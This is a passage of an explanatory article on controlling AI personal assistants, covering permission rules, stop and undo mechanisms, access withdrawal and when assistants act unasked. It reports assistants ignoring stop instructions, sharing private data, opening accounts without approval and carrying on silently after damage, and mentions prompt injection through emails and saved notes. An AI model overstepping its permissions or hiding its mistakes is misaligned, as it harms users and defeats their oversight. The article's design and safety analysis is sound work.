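Someone also has to assign the labels. Michael and Roesner found that systems of this kind often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools, so the user might be unable to mark the bank account as private. A flow limit also wouldn't stop the assistant from moving the wrong project meeting, because the move needn't reveal anything private.

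### A rule set for the moved meeting

These rules combine checks on single calls with one that depends on the calendar search:

```
If several rules apply, BLOCK beats ASK, and ASK beats ALLOW.
If no rule applies, ASK.

1. ALLOW reading the work calendar, free times and project notes.

2. ALLOW moving an event
   if nobody but the user attends it.

3. ASK once before moving an event and emailing about it
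   if the event came from this task's calendar search
   and the recipients are exactly the event's attendees.

4. BLOCK any email
   if a recipient's address is outside the company.

5. ALLOW editing a note
   if only the user can open it.
```

With these rules, the meeting request needs only one prompt. Rule 1 allows the four reading calls, rule 3 combines the calendar change and the email into that prompt, and rule 5 allows the private note. If the project note is shared, no rule applies to it, so the harness asks the user.

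If one of the six attendees is an outside consultant, rule 4 blocks the email even though the user asked the assistant to tell the attendees. Changing "BLOCK" to "ASK" would let the user approve the email, but protection against an injected email to a stranger would then depend on the user reading the prompt. It would be safer to keep "BLOCK" and exempt outside addresses already on the event's guest list.

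The rules also allow an unwanted action. Suppose the user keeps a private note for each of the two project meetings. The assistant correctly moves the budget meeting to Friday but writes the new time into the design note. Rule 5 permits the edit because only the user can open the note. Nobody gets a prompt, and a user who relies on the note may miss the design meeting on Thursday. A further condition could require the note to name the event the assistant just moved, though this would fail for a note titled only "Project".

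The assistant would also satisfy rule 3 if it moved the design meeting by mistake and emailed its attendees, so the user has to catch that error in the prompt.

### What the products let users set

Existing products offer simpler controls than this rule set. OpenAI describes four permission levels for accounts connected to ChatGPT:

- *Always ask* requires approval even for reading.
- *Allow read actions* lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
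- *Allow low-risk actions* approves what OpenAI's system considers low-risk, while riskier actions may need confirmation or fail.
- *Allow all actions* removes the additional prompts. It isn't available as a general default, but users may be able to choose it for an individual app or account.

For the meeting request, the assistant at the second level would make the four reading calls without asking and ask before making the three changes. At the third level, the user can't be sure which of the three changes would bring up a prompt, because OpenAI lists sending an email and editing a file or record among the actions that may need additional review. Users can choose different levels for a work account and a personal account, but no level has separate rules for colleagues and clients.

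Dots add Custom Rules, which let users loosen or tighten what a dot does on its own. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, these rules can't override the limits on research that a dot starts without a request. During such research, a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its tools can't directly send messages, change content in connected apps or control a browser. The article also reports that dots share their app permissions with ChatGPT and Codex. A user who relaxes a permission to finish one chat faster may therefore also relax it for a dot that works all day.

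Users can write much more precise limits than any menu offers. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends telling a dot never to send a message until the user has approved its exact wording and recipients, and says that approving one message doesn't cover later ones. For purchases, it recommends one rule for all payment methods. ChatGPT Wallet requires approval and a biometric check, but a dot can also make approved purchases with payment details saved on a shop's website. How well such rules hold depends on whether the harness enforces them or the model only reads them as instructions.

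| Product | Documented control | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Custom Rules, a separate check before actions, and limits on research without a request | No independent test |
| ChatGPT connected to a Google account | Google's scopes and ChatGPT's permission levels | Michael and Roesner got prompts in ordinary chats, but agent mode opened Gmail without asking |
| Muse | Approval before certain actions, permissions for each application, and the separate Sentinel system | No independent test; Robb reported that Muse kept sharing his address after he told it to stop |
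| Gemini Spark | Approval before certain actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase | No independent test |

Robb's report is weak evidence about whether Muse's permission settings hold, because it comes from one user and his order to stop was an instruction in the conversation.

Users can test a limit themselves. For example, someone who has blocked email to outside addresses can ask the assistant to send a harmless message to their own private account. If the message arrives, the limit has failed. If it doesn't, the harness may have blocked it, or the model may just have followed the instruction that time. The test is worth repeating in a new conversation and, if the assistant can use a browser, through the browser too.

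## Can the user stop the assistant, undo its work and withdraw its access?

Even with careful rules, an assistant will make some mistakes, such as writing the budget meeting's new time in the design meeting's note. A user who notices a mistake has to stop whatever the assistant is still doing and repair what it has already done. After a serious mistake, the user may also want to withdraw the assistant's access to the account.

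### What a stop command has to reach

When Summer Yue typed "STOP OPENCLAW", she added text to the model's input. The model receives such a message only at its next run, and it can respond with another tool call. A stop button should instead act on the harness, which can block every further call from the task, whatever the model produces.

The harness must also cancel work the task has left elsewhere, such as emails queued for sending or an automation set to run when an attendee replies. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user's event-triggered tasks can run up to a combined 30 times an hour, so one the user has forgotten could do a lot of damage overnight.

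A stop button may not stop the whole task. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, the one in Chrome's side panel stops only the web browsing. Gemini may then give up, or it may try to continue the task another way, perhaps with a browser on a remote computer or a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click the Stop button in Spark's text box. Google also warns that the user may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline.

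Administrators can find it just as awkward to stop an employee's automation. Google's *Stop a Workspace Studio flow as an admin* tells them to find the automation's ID and ask Google's support staff to stop it. If they can't wait, they can turn off all of that employee's automations.

Some calls will already be under way when the user presses stop. If the harness has passed an email to the mail service, the service may still send it. If the connection then drops before the service replies, the harness can't tell whether the email went out. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that an application's current state may be hidden, delayed or out of date while an assistant works in it. The report after a stop should therefore list the steps whose outcome is unknown, as well as those the assistant finished or never started.

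### A task stopped halfway

If the user stops the meeting errand just after the calendar change, the event is on Friday but the project note still lists Thursday. The attendees may have received an automatic notification with no explanation. If the user stops it after the email, only the note is wrong, which is easier to overlook because everything the attendees can see is consistent. After either stop, the harness should offer to finish the remaining steps or reverse the earlier ones.

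A single database can avoid half-finished work by making a group of changes together or not at all. Calendar, mail and notes services usually share no such mechanism. *POLAR* (2026) describes recent assistant systems that use sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action that offsets its effect. If the job fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order. For example, if an assistant had moved a meeting, sent an email about it and edited a note, the program would restore the note, send a correction and move the meeting back.

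Other work may already depend on the steps the user wants to reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several assistants work at the same time, reversing one assistant's actions may require coordinating with the others. For example, if one assistant moved a meeting to Friday and a travel assistant has already bought a train ticket for it, moving the meeting back leaves the user with a useless ticket.

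An assistant that resumes a stopped task may repeat actions it has already taken. Some harnesses save a task's state at intervals so that they can return to it. If the assistant sent an email after the last save, it may send it again when it resumes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on five software frameworks in which returning to a saved state led to double payments and unauthorised mail forwarding. To prevent repeats, the harness has to keep a separate record of what has already gone out.

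### Four ways to limit the damage

Restoring an earlier version removes a mistake, while a compensating action leaves it in place and tries to offset it. Staging holds back a change until the user has had a chance to review it. The assistant can also choose a more reversible way to reach the same goal, such as archiving emails instead of deleting them.

| | Restore | Compensate | Stage | Choose a reversible route |
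|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the project note | Put back the saved text | Add a line correcting the error | Show the edit as a suggestion | Add the new time below the old one |
| Move the calendar event | Move it back; the attendees see both changes | Explain the mix-up to the attendees | Hold the change until the user confirms it | Block the time on Friday privately and keep the Thursday event until the attendees agree |
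| Send the email | Not possible | Send a correction | Keep it as a draft, or delay sending | Send a link to a shared note that the user can still correct |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A private note with a saved earlier version meets all three. A moved event does not if attendees have seen the new time, and neither does an email once it has reached someone else.

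A change that sends notifications as a side effect is harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi currently classify it by whether the change itself is recoverable, but acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Their approach could make the calendar change look fully restorable, even though attendees learn about it from the notification.

Restoring an earlier version of a file can also erase other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a program edited a file, a second edit changed another paragraph, and the researchers then restored the original file. This erased the later edit in all four variants of the test. A method that compared the file's versions removed only the program's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. When undoing its change to a shared project note, the assistant should therefore remove its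 own line and not restore an earlier version of the whole note.

An assistant working in a browser can lose text that no service has saved. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. These tests used artificial files and pages, and the results may differ on websites that save drafts themselves.

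Compensation usually has drawbacks. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives as examples correcting a sent email and cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. A correction to the six attendees interrupts them again, and anyone who reads only the first email will still come on the wrong day.

An undo button should show these differences. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a window that previews which steps the system can restore and marks the effects it can't reverse. For the meeting, the window could turn the log entry's notes on reversing each change into buttons. In Gemini Spark, the user currently has to follow a link in the confirmation and reverse the change by hand in the Google application.

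None of this can make people forget what they have read. If the email included a confidential figure from the project note, six people now know it, and a correction may draw their attention to it. Shane Mac's colleagues could read his bank balances in Slack for two hours, and removing the balances could not undo that. The assistant also cannot restore the Friday appointment that an attendee has cancelled to make room for the meeting. Staging avoids such harm if the user catches the mistake before anyone else sees it.

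### Holding changes to files for review

The most detailed evidence on staging concerns files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is named after "YOLO mode", a setting that lets an assistant act without asking. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly about programming assistants. Of the reports, 158 describe actual harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

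Among the cases of harm or attack whose outcome is known, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data or an effect that nobody could reverse, such as a leaked password. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and the remaining 31% were easy to fix. Users can't rely on the assistant to tell them that something needs repair, because it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was recorded.

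Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some involving both. In 28 reports, the assistant lost an instruction during compaction, which Yue believed had also happened to her assistant. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then used an AI assistant to label the whole set and reviewed its work. Because people chose to publish these reports, the figures don't show how often assistants damage files. They may also overstate permanent loss, since people who recovered a file easily had less reason to write about it.

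YoloFS is a file system for Linux that sits between the assistant and the disk. When the assistant changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. The assistant sees the changed version and can keep working. At the end, the user reviews the changes and applies or discards them. The assistant cannot apply or discard them itself.

After each command, YoloFS also saves a snapshot and lists the files it changed. If the list looks wrong, the assistant can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. Reading a password file can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before letting the assistant open files that no rule covers yet.

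The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a formatting tool also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as part of the job, but the originals were safe because the changes were still waiting for review. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9.

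A script, not a person, answered the prompts in these tests, and the 11 projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier to spot. In the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage, a user would have had to catch it in the final review. They might well have missed it, since people often missed errors in Magentic-UI's finished work.

YoloFS also protects only files on the user's computer, while most calendars and mailboxes are on a provider's servers. A harness could hold back a calendar change in the same way and mark it as pending, but someone else might take the Friday slot before the user reviews it. Staging also delays any step that depends on an outside response, because the assistant can't collect replies to an email it hasn't sent. The researchers suggest their approach could extend to other systems, but they tested it only on files.

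No known test has had people try to stop an assistant or undo its work in live mail, calendar or notes accounts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on assistants with lasting memory, found only 27 that offered any way to roll back changes. Anthropic's figures show how often people interrupt Claude Code in real use, but not whether they do so in time to prevent harm.

### Withdrawing access

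To stop using an assistant completely, a user may have to disconnect the account, end scheduled work and delete what the assistant has stored. In ChatGPT and Gemini Spark, none of the following actions does all three.

| What the user does | Access to the account | Scheduled work | Memories and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnects an account from ChatGPT | Ends for that connection | Tasks may remain on the list, but those that need the account should stop working | Remain |
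| Deletes a scheduled ChatGPT task | Remains | Ends, except for copies that other people have made | The task's chat remains |
| Deletes the chat belonging to a ChatGPT task | Remains | Pauses | The chat goes, but a memory saved from it may remain |
| Turns off Gemini Spark | The user manages connected apps separately | Pauses, and resumes if the user turns Spark back on | Data in the remote browser and computer goes; tasks, conversations and files remain |

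Disconnecting may not end all access to the same information. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that other connected accounts can stay active. If an employer has set up its own synchronised copy of the data, that copy can also stay available to other authorised users after one employee disconnects. Deleting memories doesn't disconnect any account.

To remove a remembered fact from ChatGPT, the user has to find every place that contains it. The places OpenAI lists are saved memories, the memory summary, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Dots don't let the user delete individual remembered facts.

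Assistants can schedule tasks the user never set up. For example, connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a weekly finances update, which the user has to pause or delete separately. Cancelling a subscription is a poor way to stop an assistant. In Gemini Spark, cancelling pauses the schedules but lets tasks already in progress finish, according to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*.

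OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, so the user can end the program and delete its memory files directly. However, its access tokens may still work until the user revokes them with the mail and calendar providers. Revoking tokens with the provider, which then refuses access even if the assistant's disconnect button fails, is also a useful precaution with other assistants.

After an ordinary mistake, it makes sense for the user to stop the task and have the assistant undo what it can before disconnecting it, because an assistant without calendar access can't, for example, return a meeting to its original time. If the assistant is still sending messages or may be following an attacker's instructions, the user should disconnect it at once and undo the changes by hand.

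## When should an assistant act without being asked?

An assistant can reasonably take more initiative when its mistakes are easy to undo than when they are permanent. So far, the user has asked the assistant for help with the meeting. Suppose instead that on Wednesday evening, one of the six attendees emails to say she can't come to Thursday's budget meeting, and the user hasn't opened the message yet. The assistant can read the inbox and could move the meeting, but nobody has asked it to do anything.

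### Six degrees of initiative

| Degree | What the assistant does about her email | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing | Her email, on opening the inbox |
| Prepare privately | Looks up Friday's free times and drafts a message to the attendees | Nothing, until they ask about the meeting |
| Suggest | Shows that all six are free on Friday at 14:00 | A line they can ignore |
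| Ask | Asks whether to move the meeting, and waits | A question |
| Act and report | Moves the meeting, emails the attendees and tells the user | A finished change |
| Act silently | Does the same without telling the user | Nothing, unless they check the calendar or the activity log |

Unlike a question, a suggestion doesn't hold up any work until the user answers. How much the assistant should do without asking depends more on the action than on the assistant. When handling a single email, it might draft a message privately, ask before moving a meeting, and correct a private note without asking, then report the correction.

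Reporting an action helps only if the user can still do something about it. Muse reported the keyboard sale to Matt Robb only after the buyer had come and left.

An assistant that acts only when asked can also fail its user, because people can't ask for help with something they have forgotten. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* relays an example from OpenAI in which a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot noticed this and prepared an invoice without being asked, but sent it only after the tester approved.

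### LookOut

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described a program that had to make a similar choice. He wanted to combine the two sides of the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step, and the person can correct the software's guesses by hand.

LookOut was a program that worked on top of Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from what the user did. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether to act, or acted without asking.

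At most, LookOut worked out the date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit and save. That is closer to preparing a draft than to moving a meeting with six attendees. If LookOut couldn't identify the day, it opened the most relevant week. Horvitz preferred software that does less but gets it right. Similarly, an assistant that can't tell which of two project meetings the user means could show Thursday's calendar with both of them in it.

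If LookOut asked a question and got no reply, it withdrew. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help, but it never took silence as a yes. An assistant that announces "I'll move the meeting in ten minutes unless you object" does take silence as a yes, which is the same as acting without asking if the user is away from the phone.

### Comparing the three options

LookOut chose between its options by expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The values below are invented for illustration:

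| | The user wants the action | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −3 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Asking is never the best outcome in either column, because it interrupts the user, but it is never a disaster either. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

- Act: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3
- Ask: 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.1*p*
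- Do nothing: 0 + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.27. Acting and asking are equally good when 4*p* − 3 = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.95. So the assistant should do nothing when *p* is below 0.27, ask when it is between 0.27 and 0.95, and act when it is above 0.95.

The upper threshold is high because carrying out an unwanted action loses 3.7 compared with asking first, while asking about a wanted action loses only 0.2 compared with doing it.

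Suppose the user can undo the action, which raises the value of an unwanted action from −3 to 0. Acting is then worth *p*, and the upper threshold falls to about 0.78. This assumption might hold for an edit to a private note, but not for an email.

Horvitz's scale runs from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the thresholds. LookOut came with default values, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly.

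### What the calculation leaves out

The thresholds are only as good as the numbers behind them. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption | Do nothing below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| The user can undo the action | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| The user can undo it, but notices only half of the unwanted actions | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| An unwanted action also costs six other people 0.5 each | 0.27 | 0.97 |
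| The user is busy, so asking costs 0.3 more | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| The user mistakenly approves a quarter of the unwanted actions | 0.60 | 0.93 |

An undo button is much less useful if people don't notice half of the assistant's mistakes. This is a realistic worry, because people missed many silent errors in the checking experiments.

The last row shows that a weak suggestion can do harm even when the assistant asks first, because the user may approve it. The row's figure of a quarter is roughly the share of unsafe requests that people approved with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. At that rate, an assistant with a 40% chance of being right should say nothing, whereas with the original values it should ask.

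In the row for the busy user, the assistant asks less often but also needs less certainty to act on its own, so someone in the middle of a presentation would get fewer questions and more unrequested changes. This is because the example assumes that acting takes none of the user's attention. LookOut's actions did take attention because they opened a window on the screen. Horvitz therefore noted that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. An assistant on a remote computer opens no window, so developers who count only interruptions will be tempted to let it act more. It would usually be better for the assistant to prepare the change and ask once the presentation is over.

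This assumes that *p* is calibrated. If an assistant rates a hundred actions at 95%, the user should want about 95 of them. Suppose an assistant estimates *p* at 97% when the true figure is 85%. Using 97%, it would calculate that acting is worth 0.88 and asking 0.80, so it would act. At 85%, acting is worth 0.40 and asking about 0.79.

LookOut had a fairly good way to improve its estimates because it answered one narrow question and could observe whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. Today's assistants can do thousands of different things, and users don't comment on most of them. Even when users do comment, feedback accumulates slowly. If a user wants 95% of an assistant's actions in the long run, they could easily want anywhere from 90 to 99 of a given hundred, so one user's record would hardly show whether the assistant belongs above the threshold.

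The consequences of asking or acting are no easier to estimate. An assistant can count the clicks a question takes, but it can't see that an attendee is a client whom the user has already put off twice. A higher *p* also doesn't reduce the harm to other people. The user may be certain to want the meeting moved even though two attendees have made plans for Friday.

People may also want a result without wanting the assistant to produce it unasked. The students who tried OpenClaw wanted the professor to get an email, but many objected when the assistant sent it without a preview. If delegation regret lowers the value of a wanted action from 1 to 0.7, asking is better than acting at every value of *p*, even when the assistant is certain. Some people may also value making the decision themselves, which is part of the sense of agency.

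A high *p* also does not authorise the assistant to act. Tom's Guide points out that a $100 budget for a coffee maker is a spending limit, not an order to buy one. The assistant may be right that the user would like a particular machine and still not have permission to buy it.

### What people say they want help with

One way to estimate *p* is to ask users in advance when they would like help. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers to that sort of question with the choices they made.

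The study had 50 participants who regularly handled email at work. They read descriptions of emails that a project manager at a large technology company might receive. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to answer them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine or new. Each feature had two levels, which gave 16 scenarios. Each participant saw 15 pairs, for 750 comparisons in all, and chose the email in each pair that they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. They then ranked the four features by how much each had mattered to them.

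Participants ranked urgency first (average rank 2.06), closely followed by effort (2.18). In their choices, however, effort correlated with how strongly they preferred help (0.597), while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Sender importance and routine content each had a weak correlation (0.244) that could have been due to chance.

People mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they wrote while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that people remember urgent emails more easily because they are stressful, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort.

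The researchers overstate this when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. People ranked effort second of four features, almost level with urgency, so they were mainly wrong about urgency. The practical difference was also modest. A rule that weighted the features by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on people's actual choices. Even the best rule was wrong in almost two out of five cases, so it would be a poor basis for acting when the threshold is 95%.

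The study also doesn't give a value for *p*, because participants had to pick one email from each pair even if they wanted help with neither. The emails were imaginary, and the help was a draft that the user could read before it was sent. People might care much more about the sender if the assistant replied by itself.

Lai and colleagues recommend that assistants learn from what users accept and override, and rely less on settings. This makes sense for deciding when to offer a draft, but settings also let users give or refuse permission. A user who says "never reply to my manager for me" is refusing permission, not predicting their own behaviour, so the assistant shouldn't overrule them because they accepted the last ten drafts.

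### Reminders and the right moment

Assistants have made suggestions in ordinary use for longer than they have acted without being asked. From 2020 to 2023, Microsoft offered Outlook users a morning email called the Viva Daily Briefing. It listed things they had promised to do, things others had asked of them, and things they had asked of others, which software found by searching their messages. Users could mark an item as done or set a reminder.

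For *AI-Powered Reminders for Collaborative Tasks*, Morrison, Iqbal and Horvitz (2024) interviewed 11 Microsoft employees about the briefing and then surveyed a wider group. One interviewee relied on it every day to keep promises to teammates. Horvitz describes promising to think about a conference invitation and then forgetting it. The briefing reminded him as the deadline approached, and the paper he submitted won an award.

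These accounts show how valuable a good reminder can be, but not how often the reminders were good. The participants worked for the company that made the service and reported their own experience. The study also had no comparison group without the briefing, so it can't establish whether the briefing helped people keep more of their promises.

The calculation helps to explain why such a list can be useful even if it is wrong quite often. Suppose a line in the morning email is worth 0.6 if the user wants the help, since they still have to act on it, and 0.95 if they don't, since they only have to glance at it. Suggesting is then better than silence once the probability that the user wants help passes about 0.08, and better than asking until it reaches about 0.56. An assistant that is 30% sure should therefore add a line to the list rather than ask a question. However, the value of 0.95 is unlikely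 to hold for a list of forty lines, because the user would stop reading it.

An assistant that puts its suggestions in a morning list doesn't have to choose a moment for each one, but it can't help with something that comes up at noon and needs attention by two. For LookOut, Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The delay, measured in seconds, grew with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to hold back its offer of help until the user had probably finished reading. It could also learn an individual user's habits.

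Lai and colleagues review interruption research that found people react faster and feel less frustrated when help arrives at a natural break in their work. An assistant connected to a calendar can identify some of these breaks, such as the end of a meeting, but it can't detect that the user has started a difficult report during an hour the calendar shows as free.

Waiting to ask can also cause problems. A question about Thursday afternoon's budget meeting can wait until breakfast, but if the meeting starts in twenty minutes and the attendee has just cancelled, the question is worth asking even at a bad time.

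### How current products limit initiative

Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares daily updates without being asked, was OpenAI's first widely publicised step towards a proactive assistant. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said in her announcement, *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, that Pulse could draw on email and calendar and that users' feedback would shape what it did. VentureBeat reported that some people questioned whether such updates would simply distract users.

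Feedback of this kind steers the content of later updates but doesn't limit what the assistant may do. It may be enough for a feature that only produces updates, but Dots can also act, so they need firmer limits.

When a dot has no assigned work, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research in the connected apps. Engadget quotes OpenAI as saying that the tools for this research are "restricted to be read-only". Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026) reports that, for other work, Custom Rules set which actions a dot may take independently, which need approval and which it may not take at all. In the terms used above, a dot can only suggest or ask during proactive research, and the rules determine whether it may go further in its other work.

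Besides proactive research, a dot can run scheduled checks in the background, and Search Engine Journal notes that these follow different rules. During assigned work, it can operate its own browser and cloud computer. A user who has heard that dots are "read-only in the background" might wrongly conclude that a dot can't change anything while the user sleeps.

Some users like getting help they didn't ask for. In *Dots opens up*, Sabrina Ortiz (2026) describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics of such assistants. She set up a dot on her phone, gave it no further instructions, and began to receive observations that "honestly amazed" her. This is one reporter's experience from when the notifications were still new. Ortiz also reports that the activity view added in December lets users stop or redirect a dot's background tasks.

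Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that starts from notifications on the user's phone. In its main example, an airline cancels a flight. The assistant finds the affected trip, looks for other flights, checks them against the user's schedule and presents a plan. It asks for approval before it rebooks, and then it updates a meeting and sends a revised document to the people concerned. This preparation saves the user from having to do it in a hurry. But the approval prompt has to make clear whether approving the new flight also approves the messages, because a traveller at an airport gate may stop reading at the departure time.

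OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, also includes guidance on initiative. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that finds a new opportunity the user might want should check with the user. That guidance is sensible, but like any instruction to the model, it is weaker than the read-only limit, which holds whatever value the model gives *p*.

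### What read-only access leaves open

Read-only tools prevent the sort of harm that affected other people in the published incidents. A dot that is only doing proactive research can't post bank balances to Slack or give a buyer somebody's address. This assumes the restriction works as OpenAI describes it.

An assistant can infer things that the user never chose to share. A few emails from a recruiter, a new suit and two unexplained mornings off would let it guess that the user is looking for another job, even though no single account contains that fact. The Indian Express observes that dots work best when users give them broad access to their data. Broad access also makes such guesses easier.

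A dot can save such a guess, and as of 30 September 2026 users couldn't view its individual memories, Search Engine Journal reported. A wrong guess could therefore affect the dot's work for a long time without the user finding out. It could also appear at a bad moment, for instance in a notification about interview preparation while the user is sharing a screen with colleagues.

What a dot reads can also affect what it does later. OpenAI says the research tools can't *directly* send messages or change content. But if a dot saves a note during research and uses it the next day in a task that allows sending, a mistake in the note can end up in an email. An attacker might be able to use the same route by getting hidden instructions into a saved note. The checks on the later action still apply, but a user who sees the approval prompt may not know that the dot is acting on something it read by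 itself the day before. If the note and the prompt both named the original message, the user could at least look it up.

An assistant with read-only access can still interrupt the user. A dot may be unable to move the budget meeting on Wednesday evening, but it can send a notification about the attendee's email at half past ten. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* says that dots come back to the user only when something needs attention or permission. The hard part is deciding what needs attention. In this case, the assistant could prepare Friday's options overnight and show them at breakfast.

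## How is the sense of agency measured, and what does automation do to it?

If an assistant moved a meeting overnight, the user could read the log, know exactly what had happened and still not feel that they had moved the meeting themselves. Interface designers have long cared about this feeling, called the sense of agency. *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) quotes one of Ben Shneiderman's design rules, which reflects his view that people strongly want to feel in charge of the software they use. Psychologists have found ways to measure the sense of agency, and several experiments have tested how it changes when a computer takes over part of a task.

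### The feeling and the judgement

People who flip a light switch immediately feel that they turned on the light, without having to work it out. They notice this feeling mainly when something goes wrong, for instance when the light comes on before they touch the switch. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes this feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, which is the explicit conclusion "I caused that". A user who finds that an assistant has moved a meeting may not feel that they caused the change, yet judge that they did because they remember asking for it.

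People's sense of agency can be wrong. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) discusses forcing, a technique magicians use to steer spectators towards a particular card while they believe they are choosing freely. An assistant that suggests three meeting times and puts one at the top might have a similar effect.

Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate how far they caused or controlled something. This works for tasks of any length, but people may give the answer they think they should, or infer their control from the result. Someone who pressed "Go ahead" may give a high rating simply because they know they pressed it.

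### Intentional binding

People asked about their sense of agency tend to give a judgement rather than describe the feeling itself, so psychologists also use an indirect measure. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people press a key that causes a beep, they perceive the press as slightly later than it was and the beep as slightly earlier. Haggard called this shortening of the perceived interval intentional binding. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger move, people perceived the interval as longer than it was.

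Researchers can measure binding with a small on-screen clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. Participants report where the hand was when they pressed a key or heard a beep. Researchers compare these reports with those from trials in which the key does nothing or the beep comes by itself. Coyle and colleagues analysed results from 18 people, with the beep coming 250 milliseconds (ms) after the press. The press seemed 6.8 ms later, and the beep 36.1 ms earlier, than when each happened alone. The total binding was 42.9 ms, as if the delay had lasted about 207 ms.

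The other method is simply to ask people how long the interval was. Suppose someone presses a key, hears a beep 400 ms later and estimates the delay at 350 ms. The error is

350 − 400 = −50 ms.

This person may just tend to guess low, so we compare this with a trial in which a machine pushes the same person's finger onto the key. If they now estimate 430 ms, the error is +30 ms, so pressing the key voluntarily shortened the estimate by 80 ms. An actual experiment averages many such trials with varying delays.

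Interval estimates are quicker to collect and let people look at something other than a clock. Coyle and colleagues consider them less robust than the clock method, and better for comparing conditions than for measuring how much binding occurs in a single condition. The main experiments on automation all use interval estimates.

### When the computer decides and the person presses

In Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory supervised a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The computer always detected the conflict, and it took over more of the other steps from one level to the next:

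| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message and a sound showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated the delay after each trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

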